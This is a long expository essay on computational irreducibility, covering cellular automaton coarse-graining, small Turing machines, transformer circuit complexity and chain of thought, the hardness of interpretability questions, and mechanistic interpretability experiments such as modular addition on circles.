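With blocks of only two cells, about a third of the elementary rules had a reduction to two colours. Israeli and Goldenfeld had expected reductions to be rare, because a projection has to satisfy many conditions at once. A two-cell block has four possible states, and of the random four-colour rules they tried, only about one in 16 million had a reduction to two colours.

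They explain the difference by how little information there is in a block's behaviour. The table listing what happens to blocks of two cells has 128 binary digits, and the table for blocks of ten has more than 10 billion. But a short program can generate either table from the original rule, which is only eight digits long. Larger tables must therefore be increasingly regular for their size, and a projection can exploit the regularities.

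They could not prove that this makes reductions likely, so they ran two experiments. In one, they tested 10,000 automata for each combination of colours and block length, looking for patterns that could never recur. The share of automata with such a pattern approached 100% as the blocks grew. This supports their claim that almost every automaton has a reduction at a large enough scale, but the reduction is to rule 0.

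In the other experiment, they generated random rule tables from short recipes. The shorter the recipe was compared with the table, the more often they found a projection to two colours, and the share again approached 100%. It still approached 100% when they required each of the two colours to cover half of the original colours, which they did to exclude the trick with missing patterns.

This is better evidence, but the tables were random, and a real automaton's block tables may be regular in different ways. Rule 30's block tables also have very short descriptions, but nobody has found a projection for them.

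### A faster search

A projection colours each possible block of N cells black or white, so there are 2^(2^N) projections, which is 16 for N = 2, 65,536 for N = 4 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for N = 7. At a billion a second, trying all of them for N = 7 would take around 10²² years.

*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) avoids most of this work by choosing the colour of one block at a time and checking the condition along the way. Suppose we want to reduce rule 196 to rule 192 with blocks of two, and have coloured 00 white and 01 black. After two steps of rule 196, the middle block of 00 01 00 is still 01, which is black. But under rule 192, a black cell between two white ones becomes white, so we can discard all four projections that start with these two choices. For N = 4, this method and a few refinements cut the number of comparisons from 16.7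 billion to about 80 million.

Song and Grochow used an ordinary laptop to search every pair of elementary rules for reductions with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 that were not on the earlier map, all with blocks of five or six cells. Blocks of seven added no new pairs. Thirty-two of the 56 are reductions to rule 0 or to rule 255, which turns every cell black. Another 12 are to rule 204, under which cells never change, so these reductions pick out features that stay in place.

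The list may be incomplete, even though no new pairs appeared at N = 7. Song and Grochow found no reduction for 20 rules: the original 16 and rules 37, 91, 164 and 218. Each of those four has patterns it can never produce, so each must reduce to rule 0 with larger blocks. Song and Grochow have no method for proving that two rules are unconnected at *every* block length.

### Trying to outrun small Turing machines

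Researchers have also looked for shortcuts by testing every program of a very small size. In *Program-size versus Time complexity*, Joosten, Soler-Toscano and Zenil (2011) ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and all 2,985,984 with three states and two symbols, on the numbers 0 to 20. They wanted to know whether larger machines compute the same functions faster.

The two-state machines computed 74 functions. Joosten and colleagues found 3,414 three-state algorithms for the same functions, and only 122 were faster than the two-state ones. The speed-up was typically a factor of about 1.23, and they never found more than a constant factor. On average, the three-state algorithms took more than 2,000 times as long as the two-state ones.

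This is weak evidence about irreducibility, because one fast program is enough for a shortcut, however many slow ones there are. Most of the functions were also so simple that a two-state machine already computed them about as quickly as possible. The most striking exception is a two-state machine that runs for 8,388,605 steps on the number 20 and then stops with its tape as it was at the start. Other machines compute the same function in one step. Someone who had seen only the slow machine might well have thought that its result required millions of steps.

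Zenil and colleagues used the same kind of machines to test prediction directly. They stopped each machine after 1,000 steps and gave the results so far to a program that looks for formulas behind sequences of whole numbers. For example, the program fills the gap after 3, 6, 9, 12 with 15. The researchers then ran the machines for longer to check the answers. After some improvements, the program failed on only eight of 1,684 three-state machines, or 0.47%. These eight had the fastest-growing outputs, and one needed 894,481,409 steps for its last input. The researchers report finding no shortcut for them.

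They print some outputs of one of these machines, beginning 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223. Every second number is twice the one before it plus 1. The others have an obvious pattern in binary:

```
     21    10101
   1367    10101010111
1398111    101010101010101011111
```

In binary, each number alternates between 1 and 0 and ends in a run of 1s. The run is one digit long in the first number and grows by two digits each time, and the kth number has 2ᵏ⁺¹ + 2k − 1 digits in total. This rule reproduces all eleven outputs in the paper, the last of which has 42 decimal digits. That doesn't prove that the pattern continues, but there seems to be a shortcut. Zenil and colleagues attribute the program's failure to how fast the numbers grow. They also warn that converting binary outputs to decimal can keep the program from finding patterns, which may have happened here.

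The program made a similar mistake with a four-state machine whose running times were 5, 7, 19, 27, 59, 87, 179, 267 and so on. It predicted 45,925 for a later term that was actually 43,739. The alternate terms 19, 59, 179 and so on follow a simple rule, in which each is three times the previous one plus 2, and 3 × 14,579 + 2 = 43,739. The 0.47% therefore reflects the limits of one program, and we shouldn't read it as the share of machines that are irreducible.

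### What a neural network would have to learn

Neural networks are good at finding patterns, so they might find shortcuts that a formula-finding program misses. To test this, we have to separate predicting one step from predicting many. Rule 30's table has only eight entries, and a few dozen random cells will usually contain examples of all eight. A network that has learned the table can produce later rows by applying it repeatedly, but this is the same as running the rule, so perfect accuracy on single steps is not evidence of a shortcut.

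To predict a cell's colour n steps ahead in one go, a network needs the colours of 2n + 1 cells, which can be coloured in 2²ⁿ⁺¹ ways. That is about two million ways for 10 steps and about 3 × 10⁶⁰ for 100 steps. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of the 100-step cases, so the network would have to find some regularity. Rule 90 has one, the cancellation that makes its big jumps possible, but nobody knows of anything similar for rule 30.

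Errors also build up when a network predicts many steps ahead by repeating single steps. Computing one cell's state 100 steps ahead takes 10,000 cell updates, so a network that gets 99.9% of updates right will make about ten mistakes. It can therefore be accurate on the next row and still predict poorly 100 rows later.

Cisneros and colleagues use neural networks to make large patterns easier to see. One network compresses a block of 6 by 6 cells into a few numbers, and another tries to reconstruct the block from them. They also use a simpler method that marks rare blocks. In rule 18, whose pattern looks disordered, this method brings out the boundaries between regions with different backgrounds. They apply these methods to automata they have already run, so the methods can show something about how a pattern is organized but don't save any computation.

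### Which level of description matters

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because the coarse features that usually interest physicists may be simple. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* (a July 2026 preprint, not peer-reviewed) treats their reductions as exceptions, claiming that for a vast class of rules, most interesting coarse descriptions inherit the full power of universal computation. If so, moving to a coarser level would rarely help with prediction. But the preprint bases this claim on a conjecture, Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, and its theorems are about something else.

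One theorem concerns an automaton that imitates a universal Turing machine, using a coarse description that records only the symbol the machine is reading at each step. If the machine's tape starts with random symbols, the record can be random too, and then no program much shorter than the record can print it. However, the randomness comes entirely from the starting row, and a history that is impossible to compress can still be easy to predict. Under rule 240, for example, each cell copies its left neighbour, so if the first row is random, the sequence of colours at any one cell is random as well. Yet anyone who has the first row can find that cell's colour at step one million by looking one million places to the left.

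The other theorem in *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* is that no algorithm can always find the best coarse description, the one that narrows down the possible histories most for a given length. This seems right, but scientists can manage with a description that is merely useful. The preprint gives examples, such as gases, where averaging over huge numbers of molecules leaves only a few quantities that matter. Song and Grochow's search also always finishes with a definite answer when the two rules and the block length are fixed.

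Israeli and Goldenfeld also set a demanding standard by requiring the coarse rule to be right every time, which excludes predictions that are only very likely to be right. Rule 30 has no known exact reduction, but black and white were about equally common in the million cells of the central column that Wolfram examined. Between 450 and 550 of the next thousand cells will therefore very likely be black, although nobody has proved that the balance lasts.

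## Theorems on running, checking and explaining neural networks

A cellular automaton can run for any number of steps, but a neural network's forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers. Before asking whether a network is irreducible, we have to decide which part of its computation we mean.

### What one forward pass costs

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the transformer, the design behind essentially all large language models. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through its layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from earlier positions, and a second step transforms each position's vector separately. Both steps multiply vectors by grids of weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a pass needs roughly two operations per weight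 for each token. (Some models leave most of their weights idle for any given token, and then only the active ones count.)

Attention adds to this because the network compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In a model with 7 billion weights, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, applying the weights takes about 14 billion operations per token. Comparing the token with one earlier token and mixing in that token's vector takes about 4 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 524,000 operations, which adds up to half a billion for 1,000 earlier tokens and 52 billion for 100,000. Anyone who knows the design can calculate these numbers before running the model, whatever the text is about.

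Automata are hard to predict because of their long chains of dependent steps. In a forward pass, the chain is always 32 layers long, although the total work grows with the length of the text. A smaller network that nearly always gives the same answer might still replace the original. That would reduce the work by a constant factor, which does not count under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility.

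### Shallow circuits

Theorists describe the limits of a single pass through a transformer by comparing it with a threshold circuit, which is built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, report earlier proofs, some of them their own, that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

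Shallow circuits can do more than one might expect. For example, two layers of gates can determine whether an odd number of inputs are 1. The first layer tests whether at least one input is 1, at least two, and so on. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the tests give 1, 1, 1, 0. A single gate in the second layer then alternately adds and subtracts these results to get 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd.

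In the cellular automaton Rule 90, a cell's colour after 1,000 steps depends only on whether an odd number of 64 particular cells in the first row are black. After a million steps, it depends in the same way on 128 cells. A shallow circuit can therefore compute the colour without simulating the steps in between.

If predicting an automaton is P-complete, a shallow circuit probably can't predict it, though nobody has proved this. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that proving limits on encoders (transformers in which every position can also attend to later ones) would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

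### What written steps add

A language model can write intermediate tokens, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds to what the model can compute, depending on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the input length n.

| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
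| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, using one token per step. Each token records what the machine writes and which way it moves. To continue, the network needs the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape, so it looks for the token from the machine's last visit there. Attention produces averages, so position 3 appears as 3/10 after ten steps and as 3/20 after twenty. Because these numbers do not match, the proof pairs them with 1/10 and 1/20 and rescales each pair to the same length. In a simplified version of the method, (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) both become about (0.95, 0.32), so the network can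 match them as the same position.

The construction needs an idealized transformer, whose attention picks out tokens exactly and whose text and precision can grow without limit. Real models have a maximum text length, such as 256,000 tokens. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result by Li and colleagues for networks with finite precision. Written steps let a network with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

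A transformer with suitable weights can therefore run rule 30 by writing out its cells. If it writes one token per cell, each new token depends on three earlier ones, and the first thousand rows take about a million tokens. Anyone who could predict the last row with much less work would also have a shortcut for rule 30.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that many tasks of practical interest need long chains of dependent steps. In an easy Sudoku, many blanks can be filled in independently, so extra people speed up the work, but in a hard one each blank depends on others, so they mostly have to wait. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that cellular automata, the motion of many interacting bodies, sequential decisions and mathematical questions are like the hard Sudoku. If so, adding parallel computation could not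 replace adding sequential steps.

They cite experiments on mathematics problems in which long chains of reasoning did better than majority votes among shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. In a task of controlling a simulated humanoid, networks with 8 layers of width 256 did better than networks with 4 layers of width 4,096. Depth helped the networks trained in these experiments, but shallow methods for the same tasks could still exist.

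Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image or a text over many rounds. If the network used in each round is limited to TC⁰, then under their assumptions the whole model can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many rounds. The number of rounds is therefore a poor guide to how much sequential work a problem needs.

Liu and colleagues go too far when they infer from the universality of rule 110 that finding the state of one of its cells requires simulating every step. P-completeness would at most rule out very fast parallel methods. They acknowledge that their arguments concern worst cases and that an approximate parallel solution may be good enough in practice.

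### Whether a long reply is irreducible

Step-by-step irreducibility could therefore apply to long generation, but hardly to a single pass. Even then, showing that transformers can carry out an irreducible computation doesn't show that a trained one ever does. If a user asks for the word "yes" 500 times, the model needs at least 500 passes, but we can predict the reply without running any of them. If a user asks for row 1,000 of rule 90 and the model writes out every row, we can still compute that row in six jumps.

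The best candidates for irreducible models are those that perform irreducible tasks. If a model always gave the correct colour for the nth cell of rule 30's central column, predicting its answer would be exactly as hard as computing the colour. Proving the model irreducible in this way would require proving that rule 30 has no shortcut and that the model never makes a mistake. No proof of irreducibility seems to exist for any trained model. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition doesn't strictly apply to a model whose text has a maximum length, because the definition is about what happens as n grows without limit.

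### Checking every input

Even when each run is cheap, it can be expensive to find out what a network does over all its inputs. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, show how to turn any circuit of logic gates into a network. They use units that apply the function relu(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For inputs that are 0 or 1, two of the gates are:

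```
NOT x       relu(1 − x)
x AND y     relu(x + y − 1)
```

These are enough to build all the others. For example, "x or y" means the same as "not (not x and not y)".

We can translate a logical formula with 100 variables into a network that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. Deciding whether any input makes the network output 1 is then the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if, given the right hint, we can quickly confirm a yes answer. Here the hint is an input that makes the network output 1. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, so a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

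If they are right, no polynomial-time method can correctly check every such network. Unlike the questions covered by Rice's theorem, this one is decidable, so the only difficulty is the amount of computation.

Barceló and colleagues prove that a related robustness question is also NP-complete. Given a network, an input and a number k, the question is whether changing at most k parts of the input can change the output.

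### The smallest reason for a decision

Consider a small network that approves or refuses loans. Its four inputs indicate whether the applicant has an income (a), savings (b), a guarantor (c) and a past default (d), with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

```
h₁ = relu(a + b − 1)
h₂ = relu(c − d)
approve if h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1
```

An applicant with all four has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so the network approves the loan. Barceló and colleagues call a set of inputs a *sufficient reason* if fixing their values guarantees the same output whatever the other inputs are. Income and savings are a sufficient reason here, since h₁ stays at 1 for all four combinations of guarantor and default. No single input is enough, because for each one, some combination of the other three leads to a refusal. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore having an income and savings.

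We can check this by hand with four inputs. With 100 inputs, about 1.7 × 10¹³ sets of ten might be sufficient reasons, and for each set the other 90 inputs can take about 1.2 × 10²⁷ combinations of values.

A linear model, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, is much easier to explain. Suppose the weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 6 and all the inputs are 1. The first two inputs contribute 8 even if the others become 0, and no single input contributes 6, so the first two are a smallest reason. Taking the largest contributions first always works for linear models, but not for the loan network, where a guarantor counts only if there is no past default.

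Barceló and colleagues compare the cost of four questions for three kinds of model, with inputs and outputs that are 0 or 1:

| Question | Linear models | Decision trees | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can k changes alter the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Are these inputs a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k inputs? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
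| If some inputs are fixed, how many choices of the others give 1? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as showing that a formula is never true. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably remain hard even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly. Theorists believe #P-complete counting problems are harder still. As with NP, nobody has proved that these problems are slow to solve, but a fast method for any of them would disprove widely held conjectures.

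No question in this table is easier to answer for networks than for either of the other two kinds of model, which fits the common view that networks are harder to interpret. But the table also shows that a model can be transparent for one question and not for another. People regard small decision trees as easy to read, yet finding the smallest reason for a large tree's decision is NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues do not equate this computational difficulty with what people find hard to understand.

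Approximate answers can take much less computation. If we run a network on 10,000 random completions of a partly fixed input, we can usually estimate the share it approves to within one percentage point, however many inputs there are. But this is an unreliable way to find rare exceptions. If one completion in 2⁹⁰ leads to a refusal, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

### The smallest circuit

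In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a subset of a network's neurons, with the connections between them, that is responsible for some behaviour. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit in a ReLU network that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is switched off. This holds whether the circuit must match the network on a single input or on all inputs.

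They also show that it is hard to find a circuit close to the smallest size. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within a fixed number of neurons of that size, and no family of such methods can get arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. These theorems don't rule out a method that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

One of Adolfi and colleagues' proofs uses cliques, which are groups of people who all know each other. Deciding whether a crowd contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete. The proof turns the crowd into a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. The crowd contains a clique of k people exactly when the network has a sufficient circuit with k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons. For a clique of three, the circuit has three neurons for the pairs, three for the people and the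 two extra ones, or eight in all.

The loan network shows that the smallest circuit can also be misleading. The network has seven neurons, counting the inputs and the output. For the applicant who has all four features, the circuit made of income, savings, h₁ and the output leads to approval. But a smaller circuit, made of the guarantor, h₂ and the output, also leads to approval, because switching off the default neuron makes h₂ = relu(1 − 0) = 1. In the full network h₂ was 0 for this applicant, so the smallest circuit gives the right answer through a neuron that contributed nothing to the original decision. The only circuit that is right for all 16 possible applicants is the full network.

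Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, discuss the criticism that zero is an arbitrary value for a switched-off neuron. Researchers can instead patch a neuron, which means replacing its activity with its activity on another input. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham prove that finding a small set of neurons to patch is NP-hard too. They also prove that the smallest-circuit problem is NP-complete for one input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all inputs, so a circuit that is right for all inputs is probably harder to find than one that is right for a single input. The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow.

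Less ambitious questions can be easy. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit *quasi-minimal* if it is sufficient and we know at least one neuron it needs, though others may be superfluous. We can find such a circuit by switching neurons off one at a time until the output changes. For our applicant, we can switch off the guarantor, h₂ and the default without changing the output. If we then switch off income, the network refuses the loan. The circuit before that last step contains income, savings, h₁ and the output, and we know it needs income. For a network with a million neurons, this takes at most a million runs.

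Adolfi and colleagues think this helps to explain why automated methods that remove one component at a time find interesting circuits only some of the time. Some practical methods run in polynomial time. For example, the computation required by the method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that researchers examine. If P ≠ NP, polynomial-time methods can't always find the smallest circuit, but they may still find useful ones.

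### Explanations shorter than the model

Algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a job, sets a different kind of limit by restricting how short an exact explanation of a model can be. Suppose the shortest program that matches a model's outputs on all inputs is a billion digits long. Any shorter explanation that is precise enough to run as a program must give a different output for at least one input, since otherwise the billion-digit program would not be the shortest.

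This follows almost immediately from the definition, and it doesn't establish how many errors there must be. Suppose a model answers yes or no to each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs of 20 binary digits. It follows a rule that takes 100 digits to write down, except on ten inputs chosen at random. Listing these exceptions takes about 200 more digits. An explanation without them is a third as long as the full description and still right for more than 99.999% of inputs. That would be a good explanation for most purposes, but a poor one if one of the exceptions makes the model reveal a password.

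The size of a network gives only an upper limit on its complexity. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each take 112 billion bits to store, but a much shorter program might give the same outputs, and there is no general method for finding the shortest one. The limit applies only to explanations of everything the model does, not of a single output. "You have an income and savings" fully explains why one applicant got a loan without describing the rest of the network.

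In *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021) use algorithmic information theory to prove that sufficiently large datasets can mislead any learning algorithm. The algorithm finds a model that looks optimal by every test it applies to the data, but fresh data depart from the model in a way the algorithm could not have predicted. This can happen when the source of the data is more complex than the algorithm and the available data together. By analogy, if a source prints a trillion zeros and then switches to an irregular sequence, someone who has seen only the zeros cannot work out what comes next.

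In their proof, the dataset size at which deception is guaranteed depends on the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. They also show that a deceiving dataset is about as probable as any other particular dataset at least as large, but there are so many others that this does not make deception likely. The best model of the source is unpredictable, but anyone who has the algorithm, the data and any random numbers it uses can repeat the training to find out which model it produces.

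### Hard cases and ordinary ones

The hardness theorems are about worst cases. Their proofs use networks built to encode formulas or cliques, and a network trained to assess loans may be much easier to analyse. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet programs that solve it work reasonably well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers can translate some circuit questions, including how to find the smallest circuit for one input, into satisfiability problems and use those programs.

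Checking a network may also take far fewer runs than there are inputs. In the loan network, suppose the applicant has an income and savings, and we know nothing about the other two inputs. Then c − d lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. This means h₁ + h₂ lies between 1 and 2, so the network approves the loan in every case. This one calculation checks all four combinations of the unknown inputs, and the same method can sometimes replace 2⁹⁰ runs.

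The method can also fail to give an answer. For an input x that is 0 or 1, relu(x) + relu(1 − x) is always 1. But working out the range of each part separately shows only that the sum lies between 0 and 2. A checker that used only these ranges would have to return "don't know" for the question of whether the sum is always at least 1.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes even the ideal circuit questions easy, but think the evidence so far is against it. They point out that existing methods often produce circuits that are inconsistent with each other or fail to reproduce the network's behaviour. But a poor method can fail on an easy problem, so these failures are only weak evidence that the problems are hard for trained networks.

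People can also build hard cases on purpose. Suppose someone publishes the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and builds a network that reveals a password only if the input contains two factors of that number, both greater than 1. A circuit of logic gates can do the multiplication, and Barceló and colleagues' translation turns that circuit into a network. An engineer who worked out what the gates do would understand the network completely. She would also know that some input reveals the password, but she could not find it unless she could factor the number, which is believed to be hard for most large products of this kind, not just for the worst ones.

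There may be more reason for optimism about explaining regularities that nobody planted. Suppose a network with 100 binary inputs never outputs 1. If each output were decided by a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, so we would expect a reason. A no-coincidence conjecture would generalize this to the claim that every regularity this striking has a short explanation.

Such an explanation can't always be a proof. Unless NP and coNP are the same, which theorists doubt, some networks never output 1 but have no short proof of this. But a short explanation can be convincing without being a proof. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when its input satisfies a random formula with 100 variables and 1,000 conditions, each of which rules out one of the eight combinations of values for three variables. A given input meets all the conditions with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about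 10⁻⁵⁸. Since there are only about 10³⁰ inputs, this explains why the network almost certainly never outputs 1.

Even if the conjecture is true, people may be unable to find the explanation, just as nobody without Alice's primes could write her short explanation.

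## Experiments that open up trained networks

Researchers cannot determine from the hardness theorems whether trained networks have explanations people can find, so they have to look inside some of these networks. They can examine every part of a small network, but they can follow only some of what happens in a large language model.

### Training a rule array

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram (2024) looked for the simplest systems that can be trained. He calls them rule arrays, which are cellular automata in which each cell can follow a different rule at each step, for example either rule 4 or rule 146. The choice of rule at each position corresponds to a network's weights. Training changes the rule at one random position at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

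One task was to make the pattern from a single black cell survive for exactly 50 steps. Random changes easily produced arrays that do this. Different runs produced different arrays, and most of their patterns are irregular, with no visible reason for ending at step 50. In another task, the position of a black cell in the first row represents a number x, and the array has to produce a black cell in the last row at the position for f(x), where f takes only the values 0 and 1. After 50,000 attempted changes, the array came close to computing f, but Wolfram again could not identify a mechanism.

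Wolfram concludes that training samples the complicated behaviour that simple programs produce and keeps pieces that happen to do the job, rather than building mechanisms, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He expects these pieces to be computationally irreducible. If so, we can trace every step of a trained system but can't expect a high-level account of why it gives the right result. He also thinks that if we trained only systems we could understand, they would lose much of their power. He allows that some high-level explanation may still be possible, because irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, though these may have nothing to do with what we want to know.

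The experiments show that trial and error can train very simple discrete systems, and that the trained systems can look disordered. Attributing that disorder to irreducibility is an interpretation. Wolfram judged whether there was a mechanism mainly by looking at pictures of the arrays, and he did not test whether any of them had a shortcut.

Some of Wolfram's own results count against the inference. If an array has learned f, we can predict its output for any input of the kind it was trained on by computing f, without running the array. The better the training worked, the more accurate these predictions are. The shortcut does not cover starting rows with several black cells, which were not in the training data, and Wolfram found no simple rule for where they lead.

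Wolfram also trained arrays of AND and XOR operations (XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1) to compute the tables of elementary rules. Even the smallest arrays for rule 30 have no obvious structure. But the hardest tables seem to need only 15 operations, so anyone can trace all eight cases by hand in 120 operations. Another array, which he built directly from the formula for rule 30, is easy to follow but considerably larger. So an array can look random because it is compact, even when we know exactly what it computes.

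Whether a search finds an orderly solution also depends on the search method. Under rule 4 a lone black cell stays where it is, while under rule 146 it turns white. We can therefore make the pattern last 50 steps by using rule 4 everywhere except at one position, where rule 146 removes the black cell at the right moment. Wolfram points out that such solutions are easy to construct but that random changes normally miss them. When he instead made the most helpful change at every step, the search for a given lifetime found a slow but mechanical solution, though the same method got stuck on the task of learning f.

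### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the mechanism of a small network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the sum is 113 or more, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. Its training set covered 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to do nearly all the others correctly.

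This network's answers can be predicted by simple addition, but nobody knew how the network arrived at them. It turned out to use rotations. Each number n corresponds to an angle of 14n/113 of a full turn, ignoring whole turns. For example, 50 has an angle of 70.1° and 80 has an angle of 328.1°. These add up to 398.2°, which is 38.2° after removing a full turn. That is also the angle for 17, which equals 50 + 80 − 113. Because angles wrap around, the network never has to subtract 113.

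The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For 50 + 80 this gives 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and the angle of the sum. The score is 1 if the angles are equal and lower otherwise.

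One circle is not quite enough, because 25 has an angle of 35.0° and scores almost as well as 17. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles. One uses the 14 in the formula for the angle, and the others replace it with 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores for three possible answers to 50 + 80, giving the five circles equal weight for simplicity.

| Circle | 17 | 18 | 25 |
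|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with formulas. Of its 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula with one of the five frequencies. Replacing these neurons with their formulas increased the network's error measure by only 3% and changed none of its answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except the five cut the error measure by 70%. The formulas leave about 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained. Most of that seems to be noise, since the network does better without it.

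Networks can solve the same task through different mechanisms. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some transformers add on a circle in this way, using the "Clock" algorithm, while others use a different algorithm called "Pizza". *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) uses mathematics instead of training to find weights that let an even simpler network solve the task.

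Training may explain part of the contrast with the rule arrays. The network in Nanda's experiment first memorized its training sums and did badly on new ones. Its accuracy on new sums rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the data, although the circular mechanism had been developing since about the 1,400th. This transition depended on weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks kept their memorized answers and never learned to add. Wolfram's method has no such restraint, because it also keeps changes that make no difference.

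### Proofs as a measure of understanding

An explanation of a network should let us establish facts about it with less computation than running it on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested explanations by this standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They wrote 102 computer-assisted strategies for proving that a network gets at least a certain share of all possible lists right.

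The networks give larger numbers more attention and copy the numbers they attend to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the list 10, 12, 11, 5, the shares of attention are therefore about 6%, 73%, 21% and 0.01%, and the network outputs 12.

The simplest proof consists of running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists, without using this mechanism. A shorter one uses the fact that attention averages its inputs. If a network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on lists that mix them. For 10, 12, 11, 5, it is enough to check lists such as 10, 12, 10, 5 and 11, 12, 11, 5, each of which keeps the largest and last numbers and uses only one of the other two. The shortest proofs use the whole mechanism and treat attention as depending only on the size of each number. The results are averages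 over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Use the whole mechanism | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

All the networks were nearly perfect. The lower percentages are only what the shorter proofs can guarantee, because a proof must use the worst case for anything it leaves out.

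The length of a proof, compared with running every list, directly measures reducibility, or how much work we can save on a question about the network's behaviour over all inputs. Checking lists with three different numbers reduces the work by a factor of 2²², or about four million, but the guarantee is about five percentage points lower. The saving also grows with the length of the lists. With lists of ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ lists to run, while the shorter proof would need only about six times as much computation as before, though its guarantee might be weaker. A long proof is less informative, since somebody may later find a shorter one.

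The last column counts the numbers that a proof must still take from the network because the explanation does not supply them. Even the proof that uses the whole mechanism needs about 8,000 of them, and by my count of the matrices the network has only 8,320 weights. Using the mechanism saves a great deal of computation but hardly shortens the description.

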